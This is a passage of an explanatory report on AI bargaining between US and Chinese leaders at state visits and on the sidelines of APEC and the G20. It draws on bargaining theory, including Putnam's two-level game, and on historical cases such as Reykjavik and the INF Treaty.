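# AI and Security Bargaining at US–China Leaders' Summits, and the Role of APEC and the G20

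## What are leaders' summits, APEC and the G20, and what is being bargained over?

A leader-level summit is any meeting of heads of state or government, whether one travels to the other's capital or they meet during a larger event. The presidents of the United States and China have met in person in most years since 2014, and three times in 2026 by early December. They discuss trade, Taiwan and wars elsewhere, and since 2023 they have also discussed artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these meetings take place around two yearly gatherings, Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and the Group of Twenty (G20), whose members also publish their own texts on AI.

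### Kinds of meeting

The state visit is the most formal of the five ranks that American protocol gives to visits by foreign leaders, according to State Department guidelines cited in Moffett (1997), *How The U.S. Ranks The Visits Of Foreign Heads Of State*. Only a head of state can receive one, and only at the president's invitation. It includes a state dinner at the White House, a welcome ceremony on the South Lawn and a 21-gun salute. A prime minister can have an "official visit" with nearly the same honours and 19 guns. An official working visit consists of a meeting and a working lunch without ceremony, a working visit is only a meeting, and a private visit is one the leader makes without an invitation. The State Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, choose the rank together.

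Xi Jinping is China's head of state as well as the leader of its ruling party, so he qualifies for the full honours of a state visit. Japan's prime minister does not, because the emperor is head of state. South China Morning Post's *Protocol experts obsess over gifts, gaffes and deliverables* describes Kishida Fumio's trip to Washington as an official visit with a state dinner.

Two US–China state visits in 2026 produced lists of results on trade and other disputes, although the State Department's protocol chief told Moffett that state visits are mostly ceremonial and that leaders work through problems on the lower-ranked official working visits. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May as a state visit, and Washington Hispanic's *Xi Jinping asistirá al G20 en EEUU en diciembre*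 reports the same of Xi's return visit to Washington in September.

A sideline meeting is a meeting between two countries' leaders while both attend a multilateral summit, a gathering of many governments. It takes less arranging because both have a reason to travel anyway and neither has to visit the other. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on the sidelines of APEC in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that this was not a formal state visit, although Xi met Trump at the airport, a courtesy he had shown no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

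Sometimes a larger summit serves mainly as an occasion for leaders to meet separately. In October 2025, Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, just before the APEC leaders' meeting in nearby Gyeongju, then flew straight home without attending it, as Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»* reported. *What Does the G20 Do?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that talks on the margins of the G20 often overshadow the summit itself. One of its examples is the first in-person meeting between Joe Biden and Xi as presidents, at Bali in 2022.

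### Who prepares them

Leaders seldom draft the terms themselves, and ministers and trade negotiators do most of the work for a two-country meeting. American and Chinese negotiators settled the main points of the Busan deal beforehand in Kuala Lumpur, and the two presidents then formally approved the result, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). A week before Shenzhen, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed the coming meetings by phone.

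Officials call the results they prepare to announce "deliverables". The South China Morning Post reported about 70 from Kishida's visit. Jeffrey Moon, who helped organise a Chinese president's state visit to Washington in 1997, told the paper that a summit is useful mainly because both governments spend the months before it concentrating on what they can resolve.

Multilateral summits rely on sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys. The White House's *The Sherpas* (1997), a page about that year's meeting of eight industrial powers in Denver, explains that the name comes from the Nepalese guides who lead climbers up mountains. Several of the sherpas it lists were also deputy ministers. In the G20, sherpas negotiate the agenda and the final declaration over a year, while finance ministers and central bank governors run a parallel "finance track". In APEC, senior officials do the same job, meeting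 several times a year under a chair whom the host nominates.

### What a meeting leaves on paper

Governments record the outcome in several kinds of text, and the kind matters because it determines whose word stands behind a claim.

A joint statement is a text that all the governments involved have agreed on, so each can later cite its wording to the others. The yearly declarations of APEC and G20 leaders are joint statements. If the members of a multilateral meeting cannot agree on a text, the host may instead publish a chair's statement, which is the host's own summary and does not commit the other members to its wording.

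A readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. A fact sheet is also one-sided, since it is the White House's list of what it says a meeting produced. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit credits Trump with "Historic Deals with China". A spoken remark to reporters is the weakest of all, because the president or minister who made it may phrase it differently the next day.

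If Washington wrote in its readout of a meeting that "the leaders agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions" and Beijing wrote in its own that "the leaders exchanged views on AI", only Washington would be reporting a promise. Outsiders would have no agreed text to check whether the leaders had made one.

Substantive differences between the two governments' accounts usually lie in what one side leaves out. Fox News (2026) reported that the White House readout of the Beijing talks in May 2026 omitted Taiwan, while the Chinese side put a warning about the island at the centre of its account. After the Rubio–Wang call in November, the State Department said that the two had discussed Xi's coming trip to Florida and a possible three-way meeting with Russia that could advance "denuclearisation". According to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20*, the Chinese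 version omitted the three-way meeting and denuclearisation, and did not confirm the trip.

An item is much more credible when it appears in two separate accounts than in one. After the Washington visit, both governments reported a plan for a channel to handle AI incidents. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, only the White House claimed that Xi had also accepted a new American name for AI.

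Claims about what leaders agreed can depend on a spoken remark, as they did after the Shenzhen meeting. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside one from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is a proposal by one leader, and the quoted phrase does not mention armed forces.

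Deals can fall apart when they are loosely recorded. The Diplomat observed in October 2025 that this had already happened to several informal US–China deals that year because the two sides disputed what they had committed to.

### APEC and the G20

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue on trade around the Pacific. It has 21 members, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Mexico and Indonesia. APEC calls them "economies" rather than countries because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, they deal with one another there as economic entities. The term also lets APEC include Hong Kong and Taiwan, which takes part under the name Chinese Taipei.

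APEC's members decide by consensus and give every member's view equal weight. They take on no treaty obligations, and APEC's *How we work* describes their decisions as non-binding. The leaders meet once a year, with a different economy hosting each time, and a small secretariat in Singapore supports the work in between. China, the 2026 host, held the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18–19 November.

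The G20 began in 1999, when finance ministers and central bank governors of large economies started meeting after the Asian financial crisis. Heads of state and government joined in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for about 85 percent of world output and two-thirds of the world's people. Like APEC, the G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are not binding under international law. It has no permanent staff. According to the G20's website during South Africa's 2025 presidency, the presidency passes each year to a country from a different group of members, and the past, present and next hosts cooperate as a "troika".

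The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and will host the leaders on 14–15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) reports that it will be the first G20 summit in the United States since 2009.

Any member can block a sentence in a joint text, but the host has additional power because it sets the agenda and sends the invitations. In *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States, as host, would cut the G20's work to four working groups and three themes, one of them new technologies. It would not invite South Africa, a full member, but would invite Poland, which is not a member. One of Rubio's complaints was that South Africa, as host in 2025, had ignored American objections to texts that were supposed to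 be agreed by consensus.

It is unusual for the two rivals to hold the APEC and G20 chairs between them in the same year. The White House said in its May fact sheet that each country would support the other as host. The two summits gave Trump and Xi two occasions to meet in addition to their exchange of state visits.

### What is in dispute

Five AI matters come up between the two governments:

- Advanced chips: Washington forbids or licenses the sale to China of the processors that train and run the strongest AI models, and Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the best that Chinese buyers could get.
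- AI in nuclear and conventional forces: the question is which military decisions people must always take themselves, above all the use of nuclear weapons.
- AI incidents: if a dangerous event involving AI occurs in one country, its government may need a quick and trusted way to tell the other what has happened and what has not.
- Misuse: both governments worry about what criminals or hostile groups could do with capable models, and Bessent has accused "dangerous" Chinese models of a part in cyberattacks.
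- General rules: Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reported, whereas Xi argues for international cooperation and open-source AI, a contrast that The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) draws out.

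### The American term "super intelligence"

In American texts since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" or "SI" can mean what earlier texts called AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the new terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported.

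The order changed only the name, since it defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. Its full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the legal definition as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would include an ordinary spam filter. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, so the meaning may change.

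AI developers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but when the White House writes of a channel for "SI incidents", it means incidents with AI of any kind. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Xinhua also still uses "AI" in its English reports.

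### The meetings

Xi has represented China throughout. His American counterpart was Barack Obama in 2014 and 2015, Trump in 2018 and 2019, Biden from 2022 to 2024, and Trump again since 2025. The evidence that the Miami meeting will take place comes mainly from American announcements. Beijing had not confirmed Xi's trip by 20 November, according to Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. Trump has since told Fox News that Xi will come, as AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December.

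- 11–12 November 2014, Beijing: Obama's state visit, directly after the APEC summit there
- 24–25 September 2015, Washington: Xi's state visit
- 1 December 2018, Buenos Aires: sidelines of the G20 summit
- 29 June 2019, Osaka: sidelines of the G20 summit
- 14 November 2022, Bali: eve of the G20 summit
- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: during the APEC summit in San Francisco
- 16 November 2024, Lima: sidelines of the APEC summit
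- 30 October 2025, Busan: just before the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump's state visit
- Late September 2026, Washington: Xi's state visit
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: sidelines of the APEC summit
- 14–15 December 2026, Doral, near Miami: expected, on the sidelines of the G20 summit

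## Why take a stalled dispute to the leaders, and what are the objections?

Much US–China business never reaches the presidents. A dispute tends to go to a leaders' summit when the officials handling it have no authority to concede more, or when colleagues in other ministries are blocking them. Political scientists have several explanations for why leaders can sometimes succeed where those officials cannot. Most of their evidence comes from trade talks, military crises and US–Soviet relations, because leaders have discussed AI at too few summits for a statistical study.

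### Overruling the ministries

The political scientist Robert Putnam argues in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that the group with the most at stake in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, for example, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each department wrote the national position on its own issue, other governments would almost certainly reject the resulting package. Someone with authority over all the departments has to decide what to give up.

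Putnam describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with ministers, legislators, interest groups and political advisers. The leaders negotiate an agreement at the first table, and the people at the second accept or reject it. Putnam calls this acceptance "ratification" even when nobody votes, because a trade union that refuses to cooperate can block a deal just as a parliament can. Ratification also happens outside democracies. Japan's military, for example, had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

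A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that its domestic side would accept. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a government with a large win-set is easier to push around, because the other side knows it could concede more. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. Putnam thinks that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to plead domestic opposition convincingly. If so, Congress gives American negotiators a more believable excuse for refusing a concession on chips than their Chinese counterparts have.

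A president can widen the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, in ways a minister cannot. Presidents have more favours to hand out, and supporters who would distrust a deal from an official may accept it from a president they like. Putnam argues that foreign governments therefore prefer to deal with the head of government. By the same logic, a government that wants to concede nothing might do best to send a junior official.

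Presidents have little time for diplomacy. *Presidential Effort And International Outcomes* (2015) describes an "executive bottleneck", in which more diplomatic problems could benefit from a president's attention than any president can attend to. The paper tests this idea with newly collected data on American foreign policy and finds that presidents put less effort into diplomacy when other demands on them grow, and that diplomatic results get worse.

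Some cooperation does not need the leader. Malis and Thrall (2025) argue that capable embassies use their independence to pursue agreements that political leaders in Washington would not otherwise have sought. They test this by comparing embassy staffing, taken from more than 150 State Department directories, with the executive agreements the United States signed between 1989 and 2016. Experts may likewise be able to do technical work on AI among themselves, such as defining what counts as an incident, once a leader has allowed them to start.

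### Setting a deadline

A summit sets a deadline for hard decisions that officials could otherwise put off. A government that has not settled its position by then sends its president into the room with nothing to offer. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, borrow the phrase "action-forcing events" for this effect. On this view, a summit speeds up talks that diplomats are already holding at lower levels.

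Yearly gatherings such as APEC and the G20 also make it easier to schedule a meeting. Druckman and Wallensteen note that governments can be sensitive about who invites whom, because accepting an invitation may look like deferring to the other side. Rivals have often met on neutral ground for this reason. At a multilateral summit, a third government usually invites both leaders, on a date that neither chose. That advantage was missing in 2026, when China and the United States were the two hosts.

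A summit deadline puts more pressure on the leader who more badly needs something to announce, and who therefore has more reason to give way in the last week, while the other can wait. The evidence that deadlines prompt concessions is mostly the testimony of people who have organised summits, such as Jeffrey Moon, who prepared the 1997 state visit. It does not come from comparing similar disputes with and without a deadline.

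### Trading one dispute for another

Officials who handle chip licences cannot offer the other side anything on AI incidents, because a different office handles those. A leader can combine both issues in one package, a practice called issue linkage. This could lead to a deal when separate talks on each issue would fail.

Suppose Washington wants a duty to report dangerous AI incidents, and Beijing wants looser American licences for advanced chips. The illustrative numbers below show each government's gain or loss compared with no agreement, which counts as zero.

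| Proposal | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents, alone | +3 | −1 |
| Looser chip licences, alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |
| Both together, with a domestic cost of 3 to Washington | −1 | +2 |

Beijing rejects a deal on the reporting duty alone because it would lose 1, and Washington rejects a deal on the licences alone because it would also lose 1. If the leaders accept both, each side gains 3 from the measure it wants and loses 1 on the other, for a net gain of 2.

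Now suppose that members of Congress and security officials attack the president for loosening the licences, and the political damage lowers Washington's total by 3, from 2 to −1. The president should then refuse the package, even though it still suits Beijing.

A third issue could rescue the deal, because the two governments together still gain 1. If Beijing added farm purchases that cost it 1.5 and were worth 1.5 to Washington, each side would end up 0.5 ahead. If the domestic cost exceeded 4, no such payment would be enough, because the whole package would lose value. Putnam adds that the value of a payment depends on who receives it. A purchase that wins over a wavering senator helps the deal more than a larger one that pleases a senator who already supports it.

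Doubt about delivery can also stop an agreement. Beijing might have to start reporting incidents before it knew whether Congress would let the licences stand. If it puts the probability of receiving them at *p*, its expected gain, ignoring any loss at home, is 3*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one third. Washington has to make the same calculation about whether Beijing will report. It has more reason for doubt, because Beijing can count the chips that arrive, while Washington may never hear of an incident that Beijing conceals.

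Putnam also shows that a divided government can be easier to bargain with than a united one. Imagine two possible agreements, A and B:

- In a divided country, 45 percent want A but would rather have no deal than B, and another 45 percent want B but would rather have no deal than A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B but would take either. Each agreement then has 55 percent behind it when the only alternative is no deal.
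- In a more united country, 90 percent want A and would rather have no deal than B, while 10 percent would take either. Only A can pass.

By this reasoning, an American government split over chip exports has more room for a deal than one that is united against them.

Putnam's example is the 1978 summit of seven Western economies in Bonn. West Germany and Japan promised measures to raise growth, and US president Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. The governments carried out nearly all of it. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant while he "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. The deal offered people at home something no domestic vote could have produced, such as faster growth abroad,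 without changing what they wanted.

The governments at Bonn were allies, so their experience is a limited guide for Washington and Beijing. Putnam notes that foreign pressure is more likely to cause a backlash when the public sees its source as an adversary. An American senator who favours looser chip controls would gain little at home from Xi's support.

### Promising in public

When a leader makes a promise in public, opponents at home can quote it. The best-known theory of why this matters is about threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a public crisis between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers "audience costs", a penalty at home that grows as the confrontation continues. A leader who did not mean to fight would be wary of letting that penalty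 grow, so each leader's public moves help the other judge how serious they are.

If audience-cost theory extends to summits, a public pledge should be more credible than a private assurance. But a pledge to cooperate on AI is not a threat of war, and scholars dispute the theory even for crises. Some examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any audience costs. Leaders avoided threats that would limit their options, and the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency. Statistical work on military disputes suggests that most autocratic leaders also face audience costs, provided that elites can act together to punish the leader and foreigners can see this. Xi's lack of voters therefore does not by itself mean that he can break promises without consequence.

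This mechanism is poorly suited to AI. The public can punish a leader only for breaking a clear promise, and only if it can notice the breach. One government's readout of a summit is not a clear promise by the other leader. Even with a joint text, few outsiders could tell whether a military system had acted without a human decision.

A promise can also fail when the leader meant to keep it. Putnam distinguishes "voluntary defection", which is cheating, from "involuntary defection", when a leader cannot get an agreement accepted at home. Congress refused to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, after US negotiators had agreed to give it up. Japan's prime minister Satō Eisaku could not keep a promise on textiles he had made to Richard Nixon. A foreign government may not be able to tell the two apart, and a leader who has decided to break a promise can blame the legislature.

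At Bonn the negotiators worried much more about what each leader could deliver than about cheating. Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter decided to free oil prices, and the agreement contained no clause to protect them if he did not follow through. Carter's officials argued fiercely over the policy, but almost none treated the pledge as irrelevant.

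### Judging the other leader in person

Many theorists have dismissed conversation between leaders as "cheap talk", because a leader with something to hide has good reason to sound sincere. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that meeting in person is itself a way to signal intentions and makes cooperation more likely. He draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when they watch someone else do the same thing.

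*Does UNGA Matter?* (Patel, 2023), a review of research on face-to-face diplomacy, describes an experiment in which two people's brain activity synchronized when they talked face to face, but not when they could use only their voices. It also reports mixed results from experiments on bargaining. One with 80 students found no significant difference between business negotiations held in person and electronically, while an analysis of many studies found more hostility and lower profits when people negotiated online. The conditions in these experiments were very different from those of a summit, where two presidents have rehearsed their positions and speak through interpreters.

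Scholars studying how leaders judge each other's sincerity had concentrated on costly signals, meaning actions that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. In *The Personal Touch*, Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue that leaders also rely heavily on their personal impressions. Their main cases are the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain's view of Germany in the late 1930s and Ronald Reagan's view of the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. They also discuss the 1961 Vienna summit, where John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev came away with bad impressions of each other's sincerity. These cases support the claim that leaders trust their impressions, but not that they are right to, since Chamberlain was disastrously wrong about Hitler.

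Sceptics also note that even an accurate impression may not last. William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* gives their reasons: governments fall, leaders lie or change their minds, and a country's priorities shift. AI adds a further gap between a leader's intentions and a country's conduct, because companies build the most capable systems. Trump could judge correctly that Xi wants to prevent AI accidents and still know little about what a particular Chinese laboratory is doing.

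### What studies of summits have found

Druckman and Wallensteen made the most direct attempt to measure whether meetings between rivals reduce conflict. They counted 104 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, about four-fifths of them since 1990. They compared the number of meetings in each year with the number of wars each country took part in before, during and after that year.

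After the Cold War, Russian and American leaders met more often when there was more war. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was nearly the same for wars before the meetings (0.65 for Russia, 0.77 for the United States) as for wars after them (0.68 and 0.80). Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that wars prompt summits and that summits do not reduce those wars.

Yearly counts cannot show what would have happened if the leaders had not met, and none of the wars in the data was fought directly between the two powers. Druckman and Wallensteen leave open whether summits lead to arms treaties and whether the pattern would hold for the United States and China. Their result is a reason to doubt that meeting by itself calms a rivalry, but it has little bearing on whether a summit can produce something as narrow as an incident channel.

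Patel's review of research on leaders' visits more generally reports modest benefits. One study covered 13,207 visits to and from France between 1977 and 2007, and associated a French official's trip abroad with 8 percent more French exports. Another examined 86 visits by 15 leaders and found that the visiting leader's approval in the host country rose by 2.3 percentage points on average. Patel concludes that the effects "are not huge" and that nothing in the research suggests that good relationships can overcome intractable differences. The link with trade may also arise because leaders visit countries where business is already improving. Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025) compiled the first global dataset of leaders' foreign travel, and their paper, *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, still describes the subject as under-investigated.

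### Objections and replies

Leaders who skip the preparatory work may leave with less than they could have had. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, criticized Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing for this, saying that he did not think preparation was necessary and expected to steer the conversation to the outcomes he needed (quoted in Mulrenan 2026, *US presidency*). Mulrenan suggests that more detailed work beforehand might have secured further Chinese commitments, for example on soybeans.

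The objection is to how summits are run, and better preparation would answer it. Chinese practice already requires long negotiations before leaders meet. But C. V. Chen, a lawyer in Taipei, told Mulrenan that officials find it harder to arrange large results in advance now that neither power can dictate to the other.

One objection is that vague texts let both leaders claim success from a sentence that means different things to each of them. Defenders reply that a loose sentence may be all that both domestic audiences will accept, and that it can authorise officials to negotiate the details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, made a version of this argument to CBS News after the Washington visit, when he said he valued the working-level contacts, military dialogue and crisis mechanisms because they could make stability less dependent on the two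 leaders. The defence is sound only if officials do meet and fill in the details.

**Spectacle.** Dalton Albrecht, a member of an International Bar Association advisory board on trade, told Mulrenan that the Beijing meeting was a geopolitical stunt with no real attempt at substance. Putnam had a similar worry about Western summits in the 1980s. He thought leaders were getting publicity from them while avoiding agreements that might require them to give something up.

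*Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict* (Plithides, 2021) defends the publicity that summits generate. Trump's 2018 meeting in Singapore with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un produced a communiqué without specifics and did not raise Trump's approval rating, but photographs of the two leaders together made Americans less bellicose towards North Korea. A calmer public could give a president more room to compromise with Beijing, though the two governments would still have to work out the terms of an AI agreement.

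**Concessions for the sake of a success.** A leader who badly wants a meeting may make concessions to get one. *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024) builds a formal model from the observation that leaders often make concessions in return for public shows of support from abroad. *State Visits and Leader Survival* (Malis and Smith, 2020) found evidence of such exchanges. Leaders who met a US president were much less likely to lose office that year, especially through a coup or other irregular removal. In return, their governments voted more closely with the United States at the United Nations and imported more American goods. Leaders may also seek meetings for personal reasons. *Cold War Tango*, a study of US–Soviet summits, found that leaders' time in office and job security explained their wish to meet better than strategic or economic concerns did.

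Xi needs an American visit to stay in power less than most of the leaders in such data do, and in his case critics worry more about what Trump might give away. Glaser predicted in July that Washington would delay approving a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan until after Xi's September visit, though not for long. One reply is that a delay is worth accepting if the meeting lowers the risk of war. Another, based on Putnam's theory, is that Congress, the agencies and the president's own supporters will resist a concession that goes too far. But that resistance works badly against things a president can do quietly and alone, such as leaving an arms sale unsigned.

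One objection is that an understanding between Trump and Xi may not last after either man leaves office. According to a CNN analysis of the September visit, Xi seldom returns Trump's personal warmth and appears to be following a strategy meant to outlast Trump's presidency. Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, an American think tank, told CNN that the meetings were still good because the leaders' personal diplomacy had steadied relations and lowered military tension, including around Taiwan.

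In Druckman and Wallensteen's data, the number of US–Soviet and US–Russian summits changed mainly with the historical period, not with individual presidents' preferences. Summits may therefore continue under new leaders, but any particular spoken promise could still lapse.

One objection is that two presidents can settle matters that affect governments outside the room. To Albrecht, the two powers appear to be dividing up the world, with Taiwan on the wrong side of the line. An AI accident or a change in chip rules could also affect many countries that had no say.

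The usual defence of two-country summits is that fewer parties can agree faster and talk more frankly. Druckman and Wallensteen describe an advantage of larger gatherings, where broader support may make leaders more careful to carry out what they have agreed. A two-country agreement could go to APEC or the G20 afterwards for that support. This would not help Taiwan, which is not in the G20 and which Beijing regards as part of its territory.

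### Should the country in the lead agree to anything?

Trump cited the American lead in AI as a reason to limit cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters as Xi's September visit ended. CBS News reported that he put the lead at a minimum of a year or a year and a half and said some people thought it was two years. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

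These remarks contain two separate arguments. The first is that joint research, or letting Chinese inspectors into American laboratories, could give China knowledge that American companies had paid to develop. This argument is strong if the American lead is real and valuable, but weaker if the gap is only a few months or if Chinese developers could reach the same results without help.

The second argument is against limits on development, but here the American lead is a reason to accept them, because a pause that both countries obeyed would preserve that lead. China would have more reason to object, and CNN reported that many analysts expect it to. Beijing would not readily accept a mutual slowdown while it was behind, and it usually treats attempts to restrain its technology as part of a Western strategy to block its rise. Trump's refusal makes more sense if he thinks China would cheat,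 because a secret Chinese programme could catch up while American companies waited.

Advocates of agreements argue that AI poses dangers that remain even if one country takes the lead. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that Washington and Beijing should begin talks on AI while it was still early. They pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had limited nuclear weapons while remaining rivals, and they wanted Biden and Xi to begin with a private conversation about the risks each saw.

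Scientists from several countries made a related case in Beijing in March 2024. They included Andrew Yao from China, Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Stuart Russell, a British researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They called for international "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. An uncontrolled system could harm people everywhere, whichever country built it.

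The two sides disagree about whether losing ground in AI or a serious accident is the greater danger. Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins, according to CNN. If he is right, even a small loss of the US lead would be damaging. But if an accident in either country could spread to the other, the United States has an interest in how safely Chinese developers work, even if they are far behind.

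Some agreements are compatible with both views. One government can warn the other that an AI system has escaped control or disrupted a network without handing over the system itself. Trump accepted a channel for such incidents during the same visit at which he refused to open up American AI. But describing what went wrong can reveal what a system can do and how its developers test it. The more Washington values its lead, the less detail it will want to put in its reports, and the less detail it can expect in Beijing's.

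## Did leaders' meetings settle such disputes before AI?

American presidents broke deadlocks with Soviet and Chinese leaders before AI was on the agenda, but seldom in one meeting. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a missile treaty fourteen months after a summit that had ended without agreement. The tariff deal that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping unblocked in 2014 took another thirteen months to finish. The effect of their 2015 promise on commercial hacking is hard to measure. The contacts that Joe Biden and Xi tried to reopen at Bali in 2022 broke down within three months.

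### Geneva 1985 and Reykjavik 1986

The dispute was over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles that could hit Western Europe from Soviet territory or the Soviet Union from Western Europe. In the 1970s Moscow began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to negotiate while preparing to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe from the end of 1983. According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Reagan offered in 1981 to cancel those missiles if Moscow scrapped all its own intermediate-range missiles. Moscow proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, and no INF talks took place in 1984.

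When talks resumed in March 1985, the two governments had tied INF to negotiations on long-range weapons and on defences in space. Space was the hardest subject because of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down incoming missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva on 19–21 November 1985. Two officials negotiated the joint statement through the last night until about six in the morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. In the statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the leaders agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They called for early progress on an interim INF agreement and asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. They also promised not to seek military superiority, but did not define what would count as seeking it.

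The negotiators made little use of this encouragement. Gorbachev complained to Reagan in September 1986 that they were not "an inch closer to an agreement on arms reduction", and proposed a quick meeting in Iceland or London. Savranskaya and Blanton describe the American preparations in *The Reykjavik File* (2006), their collection of declassified records. Secretary of State George Shultz did not expect an agreement, and his department assumed in its briefing book that the best result would be a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Gorbachev arrived with an offer to halve all long-range nuclear weapons.

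On the second morning, 12 October, the two men settled the INF numbers in conversation, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Reagan suggested 100 warheads each in Europe, with another 100 Soviet warheads in Asia and 100 American ones on US territory. Gorbachev proposed none in Europe, kept the other two figures, and agreed to leave British and French missiles out of the count. Reagan accepted this proposal.

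Gorbachev then insisted that the whole Soviet offer was one package. He wanted both countries to stay for ten more years in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and to confine SDI work to laboratories. By the last session they were discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons, but disagreement over the word "laboratory" prevented a deal. In the American record, published by the National Security Archive, Reagan asked for the concession as a favour because he would be badly hurt at home without it. Gorbachev replied that if he gave way he would be called a *durak*, a fool. Both men cited the kind of domestic constraint that Putnam describes, and neither had the authority, or perhaps the wish, to override it.

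Issue linkage prevented a deal at Reykjavik because it tied an item the leaders had agreed on to one on which neither would move. Reagan wrote afterwards, in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, that the meeting had substantially narrowed the differences but that the Soviet package was a major step backward.

Moscow dropped the link four months later. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed it on 26 February 1987, according to notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Gorbachev at first resisted taking the SS-20s out of the package because he thought they could help delay SDI. He eventually agreed because the Soviet Union was resuming nuclear tests and needed to repair its standing in Western Europe. The day before the meeting, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had written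 that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, so only a large initiative could produce an arms agreement before Reagan left office, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

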